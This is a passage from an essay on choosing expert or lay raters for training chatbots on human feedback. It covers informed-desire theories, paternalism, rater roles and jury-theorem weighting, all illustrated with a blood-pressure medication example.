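
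The person might live every life in turn, forget each one before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Muehlhauser and Williamson report that Sobel thought this would fail too. Suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the person at the end might misjudge it, and the process might drive them mad. Sobel also pointed out that a person's outlook changes over time. The informed version of someone at 30 may give different advice from the informed version at 60, with no obvious reason to prefer one over the other.

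Muehlhauser and Williamson reply with a model based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of the person, developed along different paths and from different starting ages, and some of these would form a parliament that votes and trades. No single version would have to live every life, so none would need to forget one. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that each member would still be judging lives it had never lived and could over- or undervalue them. One reader of the essay asked why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept it as a final answer to conflicts between people.

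Sobel's difficulty is serious for the idea that each person has a single best life their informed self could identify, but it matters much less for small corrections. Railton observes that people can often say fairly definitely how someone's desires would change if one belief changed. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Railton suggests that many such steps might add up to full information, provided the order of learning makes no difference in the end, which he admits is a large assumption. A rater judging an answer about one drug needs only one or two such steps.

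But even one step can be too large if it changes the person who takes it. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done so say they love it and would never go back. The person can't know what it is like without trying it, and trying it would replace the tastes they now judge by. The vampires have known both lives, as Mill required, but becoming vampires may have given them their enthusiasm. Paul thinks some ordinary choices, such as whether to have a child, have the same structure.

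Yudkowsky makes a similar point about heroin in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but that is no reason to give it to him now. He proposes judging future experiences by a person's current values, including their views about which new desires they would like to acquire. This rules out heroin for most people, since they would hate to acquire a desire for it. It is less helpful to someone who has no settled view about becoming a parent. Paul suggests that such a person should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. An expert can tell them how other people have fared, but they may have no informed desire for the expert to represent.

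### Whether the informed self has any authority

Even if every person had only one informed self, the actual person could ask why that self's wishes should count. Connie Rosati raised this question in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Learning so much could change someone's concerns so thoroughly that the informed self would be more like a stranger. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, describes Rosati's starting point as the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about.

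Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, also examines the part of Rosati's case that concerns personal ideals. The account starts from a person's present motives, but people sometimes want to be different. A timid person may admire courage, and an advisor who only adds facts to that person's present motives may recommend a quiet life that the person would be ashamed of. Beaulieu replies that ideals are among a person's motives, so an advisor who considered all of those motives would include them.

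Muehlhauser and Williamson describe another worry, from Sobel, that an advisor used to near-perfect experience might see an ordinary life much as a healthy person sees life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky attributes this to the fact that people typically feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. An advisor with that tendency would see the actual person's life as a terrible loss, but one that compared the outcomes themselves would not, and would also correctly predict how much the person would enjoy each improvement.

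David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions why philosophers correct desires for missing information. People replace a watch's flat battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make it wrong. Enoch thinks the same reasoning applies to desire. If wanting something makes it good, an uninformed want should do so as well as an informed one. And if philosophers correct desires so that people are more likely to want good things, they are assuming that some things are good whatever anyone wants.

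Sobel, who by 2009 was defending informed desire against this objection, answers that a desire based on a mistake is not really for the option as it is. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. She wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would have. Information would show her what the marriage would actually be like, but her desire would still determine whether it is good or bad for her.

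Sobel compares this with finding out which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the person's palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure the person is equally hungry each time. They can do this without knowing which flavour the person likes best so far and without believing that the person ought to prefer any of them. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But as Sobel notes, Enoch had already granted that the objection does not apply to philosophers who offer informed desire as a replacement for the ordinary idea of a person's good. Brandt and Railton both took roughly this approach.

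Sobel's reply seems good enough for most of what raters judge, and the ice-cream test is a useful model for developers. A developer could decide in advance what lay raters need to know, brief them, and only then look at which answers they prefer. If the developer instead keeps adding facts until the raters agree with the experts, the resulting "informed preference" is just the experts' verdict.

These objections are harder to answer when a person has to choose among possible advisors. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that people can treat many hypothetical selves and procedures as authoritative to different degrees, and that nothing outside them determines which is the true one. On this view, a person cannot always defer to the self they would become, and has to decide partly for themselves who to be. The view still allows for correcting plain mistakes, such as Ron's about the drug.

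### From an informed user to an expert rater

None of these accounts mentions experts. An expert rater has much less knowledge than A+ and, unlike A+, is a different person from the user. A developer who wants to justify hiring doctors by appeal to the user's informed desire has to add several claims:

1. Lay raters choose differently from doctors because they lack a fact or believe something false.
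2. The doctors have the fact right, and their choice depends on it.
3. Users would choose as the doctors do if they learned the fact.
4. The doctors weigh the possible outcomes as the user would, or their different weights would lead to the same choice.
5. The doctors are judging what this user should read, not what they would like to read themselves.

A medical degree is evidence that doctors have the facts right, at least on medical questions, but not that they weigh outcomes as patients do. Often they don't, because doctors don't need the explanations that patients need, just as a filmgoer who already knows the start time has no wish to look it up. The developer can reduce this problem by asking raters a question like Railton's: which answer would they want this user to get, given what the user knows and cares about?

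Donald Hubin gives an example of the kind of advice these claims require. A friend who knows little about finance asks which stocks to buy, wanting only to make as much money as possible. A good adviser accepts what the friend wants and corrects the friend's beliefs. Similarly, with the blood-pressure tablets, the doctor explains the risk and the user decides whether it is worth taking.

The user wants to stop if they believe that stopping would raise their chance of a stroke by less than the largest rise they would accept. If they were informed, they would want to stop only if the true rise were below that limit. A doctor who imagines being in the user's place, but with the doctor's own attitude to risk, compares the true rise with a different limit, the largest rise the doctor would accept.

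Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping would raise the chance of a stroke over the next ten years by 2 percentage points, that every user thinks it would make no difference, and that the doctor would accept a rise of at most 0.5 points:

| User | Largest rise the user would accept (t) | Wants now | Would want if informed | Doctor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no side effects | 0.1 points | Stop | Continue | Continue |
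| Is sometimes dizzy | 1 point | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| Is exhausted every day | 3 points | Stop | Stop | Continue |

The doctor's choice matches the informed desire of the first two users but overrides that of the exhausted one. The doctor and an informed user disagree exactly when d lies between their limits. The doctor can also err by being too willing to stop. If stopping raised the risk by only 0.3 points, the doctor would stop, but the user without side effects would rather continue.

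However, raters choose between answers rather than treatments. Even the exhausted user might prefer the answer that sends them to the prescriber, who may know of another tablet that doesn't exhaust them. An answer that gets the risk wrong also doesn't help anyone weigh it. So among informed people, the share who would choose the answer that says stopping is probably fine could be much smaller than the share who would accept the risk.

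If 15% of lay raters would still choose that answer after learning the risk, compared with 75% before, training on their informed choices would produce a score gap of ln(0.15 / 0.85), or about −1.73. The gap was −2.20 with the doctors' labels and 1.10 with the uninformed lay raters' labels. The doctors' labels would therefore be a far better guide to what informed lay raters would choose than the lay raters' own labels, even though nobody asked the doctors what users want.

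This would change if both answers stated the risk correctly. Suppose both give the figure of 2 points, but one recommends continuing and the other says the choice depends on how bad the side effects are. Neither omits a fact that the other includes. If doctors mostly prefer the first and patients the second, the disagreement probably comes from doctors' attitudes to risk or their habits of giving advice, and the appeal to informed desire gives no reason to follow the doctors. A developer who gave the doctors' labels more weight on both pairs would correct a mistake in the earlier pair but override the users' aims in this one.

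An expert's recommendation also reaches the user only as text on a screen. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an advisor can reasonably want a person to have only those desires the person could rationally come to have, which depends on what the advisor could reliably convey. Both this argument and Brandt's exclusion of prestige favour answers that explain why to keep taking the tablets over answers that only tell the user to do so. But a user who has understood the risk, thought it over and still wants to stop no longer has a mistaken preference in Harsanyi's sense, so a developer who trains the chatbot to keep steering them towards the tablets needs some other justification.

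## Paternalism, authority and the three roles a rater can have

If a user understands the risk of a stroke and still wants to stop taking the tablets, a doctor has no mistake left to correct. The developer may still think this user would be better off continuing, and may train the chatbot to discourage them from stopping. Philosophers call this paternalism. Under Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition, paternalism is interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, in the belief that they will benefit.

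The paternalist in this case is the developer, who chooses the raters and writes their instructions. The doctors who rate the answers may not know how their ratings will affect what users read.

### Informing, steering and refusing

An answer can inform this user by giving the size of the risk and mentioning that a different tablet might suit them better. That isn't paternalistic, even if the developer hopes the user will change their mind, because the information helps the user make their own choice.

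An answer can also steer the user by opening with the story of someone paralysed by a stroke at 52, or by leaving out how small the added risk is for a person of the user's age. Or the chatbot can refuse to discuss stopping and tell the user to see a doctor. Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse for fear of lawsuits is protecting itself, although the user gets just as little help.

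Expert labels can push a chatbot in any of these directions. Some doctors may prefer the drier answer about the tablets because it explains more, and others because it sounds firmer, but the reward model learns only that doctors preferred it.

### Estlund's distinction between experts and bosses

The political philosopher David Estlund asks in *Democratic Authority* (2008) why the wisest citizens should not rule. He grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others. But he denies that this knowledge gives them authority, meaning the power to put others under a duty to obey. He suggests replying to anyone who infers authority from knowledge, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy.

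Estlund also thinks a fair test of expertise would fail to justify rule by experts. He holds that power over others is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people can reject any proposed list of experts. His example is Mill's plan to give educated citizens extra votes. Educated people may differ from everyone else in class, race and many other ways, and those differences may distort their judgment more than their education improves it. Estlund thinks people can reasonably object on this ground without proving that the distortion exists.

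Patients could make the same objection to a pool of doctors. They might accept that doctors know far more about the heart, but suspect that people who regularly treat strokes give too much weight to preventing strokes.

Estlund is writing about governments, which can force people to comply. His argument is weaker for chatbots, since users can ignore them, but it still partly applies because a developer sets the default advice for millions of people who have no say in it. A patient who finds one doctor too cautious can look for another, but a chatbot user doesn't know who rated the answers.

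The argument is also no reason for developers to ignore what doctors know. If cardiologists find that stopping the tablets raises the risk of a stroke by 2 percentage points, the developer has good reason to believe them and train the chatbot to give that figure. The doctors need authority only if the developer lets them decide what the user should do about that risk.

### When experts might overrule a choice

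Defenders of expert raters can reply that every answer steers the user to some extent. Every answer has to put something first, and a warm tone can influence people as much as a grave one. In the tablets case, a developer who discards the doctors' labels out of respect for users' autonomy gets a chatbot that encourages people to stop, not a neutral one, because most lay raters liked that answer. This is a good argument against treating lay labels as the respectful default. But a developer can still avoid steering that works only if the user doesn't notice it.

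The case for experts is stronger when the harm is serious and permanent. A user who takes the tablets for another two weeks can still stop afterwards, but one who stops today and has a stroke can't undo the stroke. This is a reason for a chatbot to advise the user to speak to the prescriber before stopping, but a much weaker reason to keep discouraging the user after that conversation.

Mill drew a similar line in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may seize them, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the bystander should warn them and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious or otherwise unable to think properly. A 2-point rise in the chance of a stroke is a risk of this kind, so Mill would have the chatbot only warn the user.

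Preventing harm to third parties isn't paternalism. If a bus driver asks about giving up epilepsy tablets, doing so would also endanger passengers, who have not agreed to the risk. A neurologist can estimate the chance of a seizure at the wheel, but legislators and regulators decide how much danger a driver may impose on other people.

People can also agree in advance to let experts overrule them, much as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Someone who signs up for a health service that says clinicians decide its recommendations has done something similar. Asking a general chatbot about a headache doesn't amount to such an agreement, even if the terms of service say it does.

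Estlund allows one kind of authority without actual consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, so Estlund thinks refusing doesn't release them from the duty to obey. But this authority depends on other people's urgent need as well as the attendant's training, and a user deciding about their own tablets is rarely in a similar situation.

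### Coyne's three roles

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have, and argues that why a developer should ever give way to a rater it disagrees with depends on the rater's role.

In the extension role, raters try to judge as the designers would in cases the designers have no time to consider. A designer who thinks a rater got an item wrong therefore has no reason not to overrule them.

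In the evidence role, raters tell the designers something the designers don't already know. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a joke offensive. A designer who ignores good evidence is being irrational.

In the authority role, the raters' decision counts because of who they are. It gives the designers a reason to act before anyone has shown that it is correct, much as a legislature's vote does. Coyne thinks an individual rater has no such authority. A group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions.

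The roles call for different rating projects:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' gold labels and inter-rater agreement | One verdict, usually by majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with knowledge of the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Inter-rater agreement | One verdict, usually by majority |
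| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | By a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

The checks differ because disagreement means different things in different roles. When raters estimate a fact or imitate the designers, there is a right answer, and scattered labels suggest that some raters missed it. When they represent a divided public, the division is part of what the developer wants to know, and removing the outliers would hide it.

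One objection to the authority role is that raters work for the developer, who can dismiss them. Coyne replies that an institution can create a body with power over it, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. But laws usually protect such agencies from the governments that created them. A developer that can quietly discard its panel's labels and collect new ones has not given the panel authority, even if it tells the public otherwise.

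### Mixing the roles

Coyne argues that raters can't be both an extension of the designers and an authority. If the designers select people who agree with them, train them on worked examples and overrule them when they stray, the raters lose the independence that would give them authority.

The roles of extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because a rater can't aim for both the designers' opinion and the truth when the two differ. They don't conflict if the designers only want raters to get the facts right. In that case, the designers should recruit people who know the facts, including people who disagree with the designers.

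Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an example from Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because their members are chosen at random. Experts and lay people could share the work as they do in a jury trial. Doctors could testify about the risks, and a representative panel could then decide what the chatbot should be allowed to recommend.

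Real projects have mixed the roles less carefully. Coyne places InstructGPT mainly under extension, because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But they also asked candidate raters how well they could recognize sensitive speech about different groups, which matters more if raters provide independent evidence. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 project under evidence, yet its researchers discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, which mixed the researchers' own views into the raters' judgments.

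Vague instructions can also leave raters unsure which role to take. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could read this as a question about company policy, their own values or what the public would think. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low. A developer could test this by asking similar groups of raters to judge the same answers and assigning each group a different role.

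Coyne thinks the worst confusion is telling the public that raters had one role when they had another. A company might say that independent experts or a representative panel decided how its chatbot behaves, when in fact its own staff chose the raters for their agreement and corrected their labels. Responsibility for any harm would then appear to have passed to people who never had control.

### Splitting up the tablets question

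Coyne recommends dividing rating into dimensions and choosing a role for raters in each. Questions of fact, such as whether a dose is correct, call for evidence from people who know the subject. Offensiveness depends on what a community thinks, so raters should provide evidence about its views. When reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard can settle the matter, raters can extend the designers' judgment or exercise authority.

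Coyne chooses between extension and authority partly by what is at stake. A company has some right to decide how its own product sounds, so extension suits questions of style. For political controversies, Coyne favours authority, because leaving such decisions to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. But extension has the advantage of keeping responsibility clearly with the company.

A developer could apply this advice to the blood-pressure tablets as follows:

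| Question about the answer | Role | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Does it describe the risk of stopping correctly? | Evidence about facts | Doctors |
| Would a patient find it kind? | Evidence about preferences | People who take such tablets |
| Is it as brief and informal as the company wants? | Extension | Contractors trained on the company's style |
| May a chatbot recommend for or against stopping, or only inform? | Authority | A representative panel of the public |

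This would be an improvement on asking everyone which answer is better. The doctors' views on tone would no longer count as medical knowledge, nor would the patients' preference for a warm answer count as evidence about strokes.

But the table has no row for how much risk the user should accept, and none of Coyne's roles fits that question. A representative panel may have authority over what a company builds, but that doesn't entitle it to decide how much exhaustion a stranger should put up with to avoid a stroke. If 60% of the public would keep taking the tablets, a chatbot that pressed everyone to do the same would still be paternalistic towards the other 40%. Raters can judge whether an answer gives users what they need to decide, and the decision can be left to each user.

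The dimensions are also harder to separate than they look in the table. Doctors can estimate the added risk at 2 percentage points, but whether "probably fine" describes it accurately depends partly on how much risk a person thinks is worth worrying about. A doctor who marks the phrase as a factual error may be expressing a medical judgment, a cautious temperament or both.

Someone must then combine the separate scores, and this can bring back the original problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 5% of doctors find answer A, which says that stopping is probably fine, the more accurate of the two, while 80% of patients find it kinder. On the Bradley–Terry formula, A's gap is ln(0.05 / 0.95), or −2.94, for accuracy and ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39, for kindness. If accuracy has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, the combined gap is:

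−2.94w + 1.39(1 − w)

This is zero when w is about 0.32. With any less weight on accuracy, the chatbot learns to favour A even though 95% of doctors think it is the less accurate answer.

The choice of criteria can have the same effect. With equal weights on accuracy and kindness, the average gap is −0.78, so B wins. If someone replaces kindness with warmth, politeness and encouragement, and 80% of patients prefer A on each, the average gap across the four equally weighted criteria becomes 0.30 and A wins, although no rater has changed their mind. Whoever chooses the criteria can therefore decide the result without rating any answers.

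Coyne acknowledges the weighting problem and correctly points out that every method of training on preferences has it. A single overall ranking also weighs accuracy against kindness, but with weights nobody can see. Coyne suggests asking which of the three roles should settle conflicts between dimensions. But someone then has to choose that role, and someone has to decide who makes that choice, and so on. In practice the developer decides, unless a law or a binding commitment gives the decision to somebody else.

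A developer can at least make the result depend less on the weights. It could rule out any answer that misstates a serious risk, however kind, and compare tone only among the rest. This rule would also be a value judgment, but one simple enough for outsiders to understand and challenge.

### Agreed standards and plural raters

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose asking raters a different question. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that each person's preferences change over time and between situations. A record of people's choices is therefore a poor target for a general-purpose AI system. They would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role and that all stakeholders should negotiate and agree on. For a general chatbot, the standard would be an ideal of what a good assistant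 does.

Medicine already has something like this in informed consent, which requires doctors to explain the risks and alternatives and then respect a competent patient's decision, even one they think unwise. Doctors, patients and courts developed it over decades. If stakeholders adopted a similar standard for health chatbots, they would settle how far answers may steer users before anyone rated them. Doctors could then judge whether an answer met the standard without deciding what it should be.

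Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that common training methods don't distinguish a rater's judgment about one norm from an overall judgment. A rater may think an answer respects the patient's choice and still prefer the other answer overall. Asking about the norm directly keeps the two judgments separate.

A general chatbot, though, may act as a tutor, a companion and something close to a pharmacist in one afternoon, and each role has different standards. Someone must also decide who counts as a stakeholder and what happens if the negotiation fails. Estlund's problem also applies here, because reasonable people can object to a list of stakeholders as well as to a list of experts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, and researchers pursuing it would have to answer these questions, among others.

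In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs* (2025), Kristian González Barman and colleagues argue for more varied raters. They draw on social epistemology, the study of how groups acquire knowledge, and on philosophers who think science benefits from having several competing approaches. They claim that this variety has both ethical and epistemic advantages.

A majority vote can easily lose the epistemic advantage of a varied pool. Suppose 100 raters judge an answer that recommends ibuprofen for a sore back. Five have kidney disease and know that the drug can be dangerous for them. The other 95 see nothing wrong, so a majority vote discards what the five know. The developer could instead treat the five objections as warnings and ask a doctor to check them. Coyne likewise distinguishes diversity from representation. A pool that mirrors the population may have too few people with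 a particular illness to reveal a harm that affects only them.

### How much vague principles leave to raters

Agreed standards help only if raters apply them consistently. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much freedom raters have when developers ask them which answer is "better" or "safer". They call this freedom discretion, by analogy with the freedom judges have when legal principles conflict. Unlike judges, who have to give reasons and can be overturned by higher courts, raters mostly just choose an answer.

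The researchers examined human preference data from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. For principles, they used the 21 starting statements, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that gathered principles from the public. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged which answer in each pair followed each principle better, or whether there was no clear difference.

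Each pair fell into one of three groups. In a consensus, at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other. In a conflict, some principles favoured one answer and some favoured the other. In the remaining pairs, no principle favoured either answer. Conflicts made up 15–20% of the pairs, and in these a rater had to put one principle above another.

More surprisingly, the human raters chose the answer that the principles opposed in 28.9% of the consensus pairs in Anthropic's data. In the PKU data, they did so in 14.4% of the consensus pairs when judging overall preference, 20.0% when judging helpfulness and 14.0% when judging safety. Choosing at random would give 50%.

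Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Nobody had asked the raters to follow these 21 principles, and they may have had good reasons that the list leaves out. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some of the answers. When tested as a rater, GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as expected, because its own judgments defined the consensus. The figures are better read as the share of choices that a plausible list of principles fails to explain.

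When principles conflicted, Anthropic's raters most often sided with those opposing conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They gave low priority to being helpful and to protecting free speech. This pattern is unsurprising in data about avoiding harm. No principle won every time, but the raters had worked out their own rough, unwritten order of priorities.

Training also only partly preserved the raters' ranking of the principles. The researchers compared rankings on a scale where 0% means the same order and 100% means the reverse. Reward models they trained on Anthropic's data differed from the human raters by 14% and 21%. The chatbots trained with those reward models differed by 71% and 44%, slightly more than before this training. So a developer could choose its raters carefully and still get a chatbot whose priorities differ from theirs.

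### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers now publish long documents describing how their models should behave, which leave less for raters to decide by instinct. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. It ranks instructions by how hard they are to override. Users and outside developers can't change "root" rules, but even a hint can override "guidelines". For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. OpenAI says it prefers to make instructions guidelines wherever possible, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". For mistakes such as a wrong medication dose, its remedies include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

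The same version protects users from some of their own choices. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it added a section on supporting people's ties to the wider world. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot, even when someone sees it as a companion. It is a root-level section, so an adult who wants a chatbot as their only confidant can't switch it off. This is paternalism by Dworkin's definition, though mild, and OpenAI evidently thinks the harm is serious enough to justify it.

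In December 2025 OpenAI went further for users aged 13 to 17, adding principles that tell the model to encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* reports that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft and favours a more protective approach for young users. Few people would object, since even Mill excluded children from his argument for liberty. In Coyne's terms the psychologists provided evidence, because they gave advice and OpenAI made the decision.

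An update in August 2026 clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. If the user with the tablets thinks normal readings mean they no longer need treatment, they hold such a premise. Correcting it would inform them and leave the choice with them.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its general-purpose Claude models to have. It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to consider their long-term flourishing as well as what they want at the moment. It treats paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, and flattery and encouraging isolation as harmful. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. That would favour telling the exhausted patient about the risk and then accepting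 their decision.

Under the constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, a test close to informed desire. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can simply write it, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. The test makes the user's own aims the standard, though Claude still has to guess what they are.

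Both companies wrote these rules largely by themselves. Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of Claude's constitution, with contributions from other people inside and outside Anthropic and from several Claude models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing such rules gives people something concrete to question and improve. Publication makes it easier to object but doesn't oblige the company to change anything.

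For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. The respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. OpenAI chose which changes to adopt, so the respondents gave it evidence about public opinion but had no authority over the result.

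## How much weight one expert should get against many lay raters

Some disagreements between doctors and lay raters are about facts, such as whether normal readings while taking the tablets mean the patient is cured. For questions with a correct answer, a developer can calculate how much weight to give one expert relative to a group of lay raters. The calculation depends on how often each rater is right and on whether the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

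### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first result of this kind in 1785. It is the jury theorem that Saunders cites in defence of Mill's majority rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. The members must be competent, meaning that each has the same probability of being right and that this probability is above one half. They must also err independently. Larger groups are then right more often, and the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right.

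Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lay rater answers 60% of medical questions correctly and an expert answers 90% correctly. A majority of 11 lay raters is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 21 is right 83% of the time. The figure is 89.8% for 39 lay raters and 90.3% for 41. So about 40 independent lay raters are as accurate as one expert, and a developer should hire the expert if the expert's fee is less than 40 times a lay rater's.

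### The best weights for independent raters

Developers often want to combine answers from both groups. In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to do this when raters are independent and their accuracy is known. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof.

Assume that answers A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. If A is correct, the probability of getting exactly the votes the developer received is p for each rater who chose A, multiplied by 1 − p for each rater who chose B. If B is correct, the two factors swap places. Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds that A is correct:

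odds for A = (product of p / (1 − p) over A's supporters) / (product of p / (1 − p) over B's supporters)

The developer should choose A if these odds are above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each rater gets the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. No other rule does better. Any set of votes could have come about in two ways, one with A correct and one with B correct, and every rule must get one of these cases wrong. The log-odds rule always gives up the less probable one. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives the weights from the same pairing of opposite cases.

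| Rater's accuracy p | Weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A rater who guesses gets no weight. A rater who is right only 10% of the time gets a negative weight, because the developer can reverse that rater's answers and learn as much from them as from an expert who is right 90% of the time.

The expert at 90% weighs as much as 5.4 lay raters at 60%. Five lay raters who all disagree with the expert have a total weight of 2.03 and lose, while six have 2.43 and win. Both results are close, since the expert is right only 54% of the time against five unanimous lay raters, and six unanimous lay raters are right only 56% of the time against the expert.

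If the lay raters disagree among themselves, their votes partly cancel and only the margin counts. Twenty lay raters who split 12 to 8 against the expert lose because their margin is only four, but a 13 to 7 split gives them a margin of six, which is enough to win. Six lay raters who all agree can therefore outvote an expert, although it takes about 40 to match one. Lay raters who are right 60% of the time produce an average margin of only one vote in five towards the right answer, so small groups rarely reach a margin of six.

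Combining experts and lay raters is better than using either group alone. An expert and 40 lay raters with these weights are right about 95% of the time. But adding only five lay raters to an expert wastes money, because they can never change the result.

Developers rarely know a rater's exact accuracy, but they can estimate it with test questions that have gold labels. When accuracy is high, small errors in the estimate change the weight a lot. An expert who gets 18 of 20 test questions right has a weight of 2.20. With 17 right the weight would be 1.73, and with 19 it would be 2.94, so one test question can change the expert's weight by more than a lay rater's entire weight. With all 20 right, the expert's weight would be infinite.

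Berend and Kontorovich show that no rule is best for every set of unknown accuracies. For very short tests, they analyse a safer weight, p − ½, which gives the expert 0.4 and each lay rater 0.1, so five lay raters outvote the expert. They point out that this rule can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert. Another option is to start from a prior belief about how accurate raters usually are. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at first, an expert with ten right answers out of ten gets a weight of ln(11), or 2.40, instead of infinity.

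### When lay raters share a mistake

Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind the log-odds rule. Lay raters are unlikely to satisfy it. They have read the same websites and heard the same advice, and a fluent wrong answer can fool many of them at once.

Suppose lay raters are right 65% of the time on four-fifths of the questions. The other fifth are misleading, and on these they are right only 40% of the time. Their average accuracy is still 60% (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.40), so an ordinary test would not distinguish them from the independent raters above. Majorities of the two groups perform very differently:

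| Lay raters voting | Majority's accuracy if errors are independent | Majority's accuracy with misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% |
| 41 | 90% | 80% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

A majority vote among many raters gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. Its accuracy peaks at 80.5% with 67 raters and then falls slowly to 80%, so it never matches the expert.

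The log-odds weights also fail here. On a misleading question, 101 lay raters favour the wrong answer by about 20 votes on average. At 0.41 each, those votes total about 8, which outweighs the expert's 2.20. A developer who combined these lay raters' answers with the expert's would reduce accuracy from 90% to just over 80%, and most of the new mistakes would be on the questions where the expert was most needed.

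It is better to treat the crowd as one source. If the developer knows only which answer a very large crowd favours, and such crowds are right 80% of the time, the crowd's weight is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, however many people it contains. A single expert who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the crowd's, outweighs it with a weight of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. Similarly, if ten such doctors all learned the same outdated rule, the tenth adds much less than 2.20 to their combined weight.

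In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are in tension. In the example, lay raters are competent on average, but their errors are correlated because misleading questions fool many of them together. If the developer considers a single misleading question, the raters' errors may be independent, but the raters are no longer competent on that question. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from unjustified premises. They defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable, which holds in the example up to 67 raters.

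### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

Gold labels are expensive, and for hard questions a developer may not have any. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the correct answers and the raters' accuracy together, using only the raters' labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply a version of it to preference data. It works roughly as follows:

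1. Make a first guess at the correct answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each label when a particular answer is correct. A table of these rates, called a confusion matrix, can show specific habits, such as calling too many pairs a tie.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate how probable each answer is. With two answers and equal error rates for both, this is the log-odds rule with estimated accuracies.
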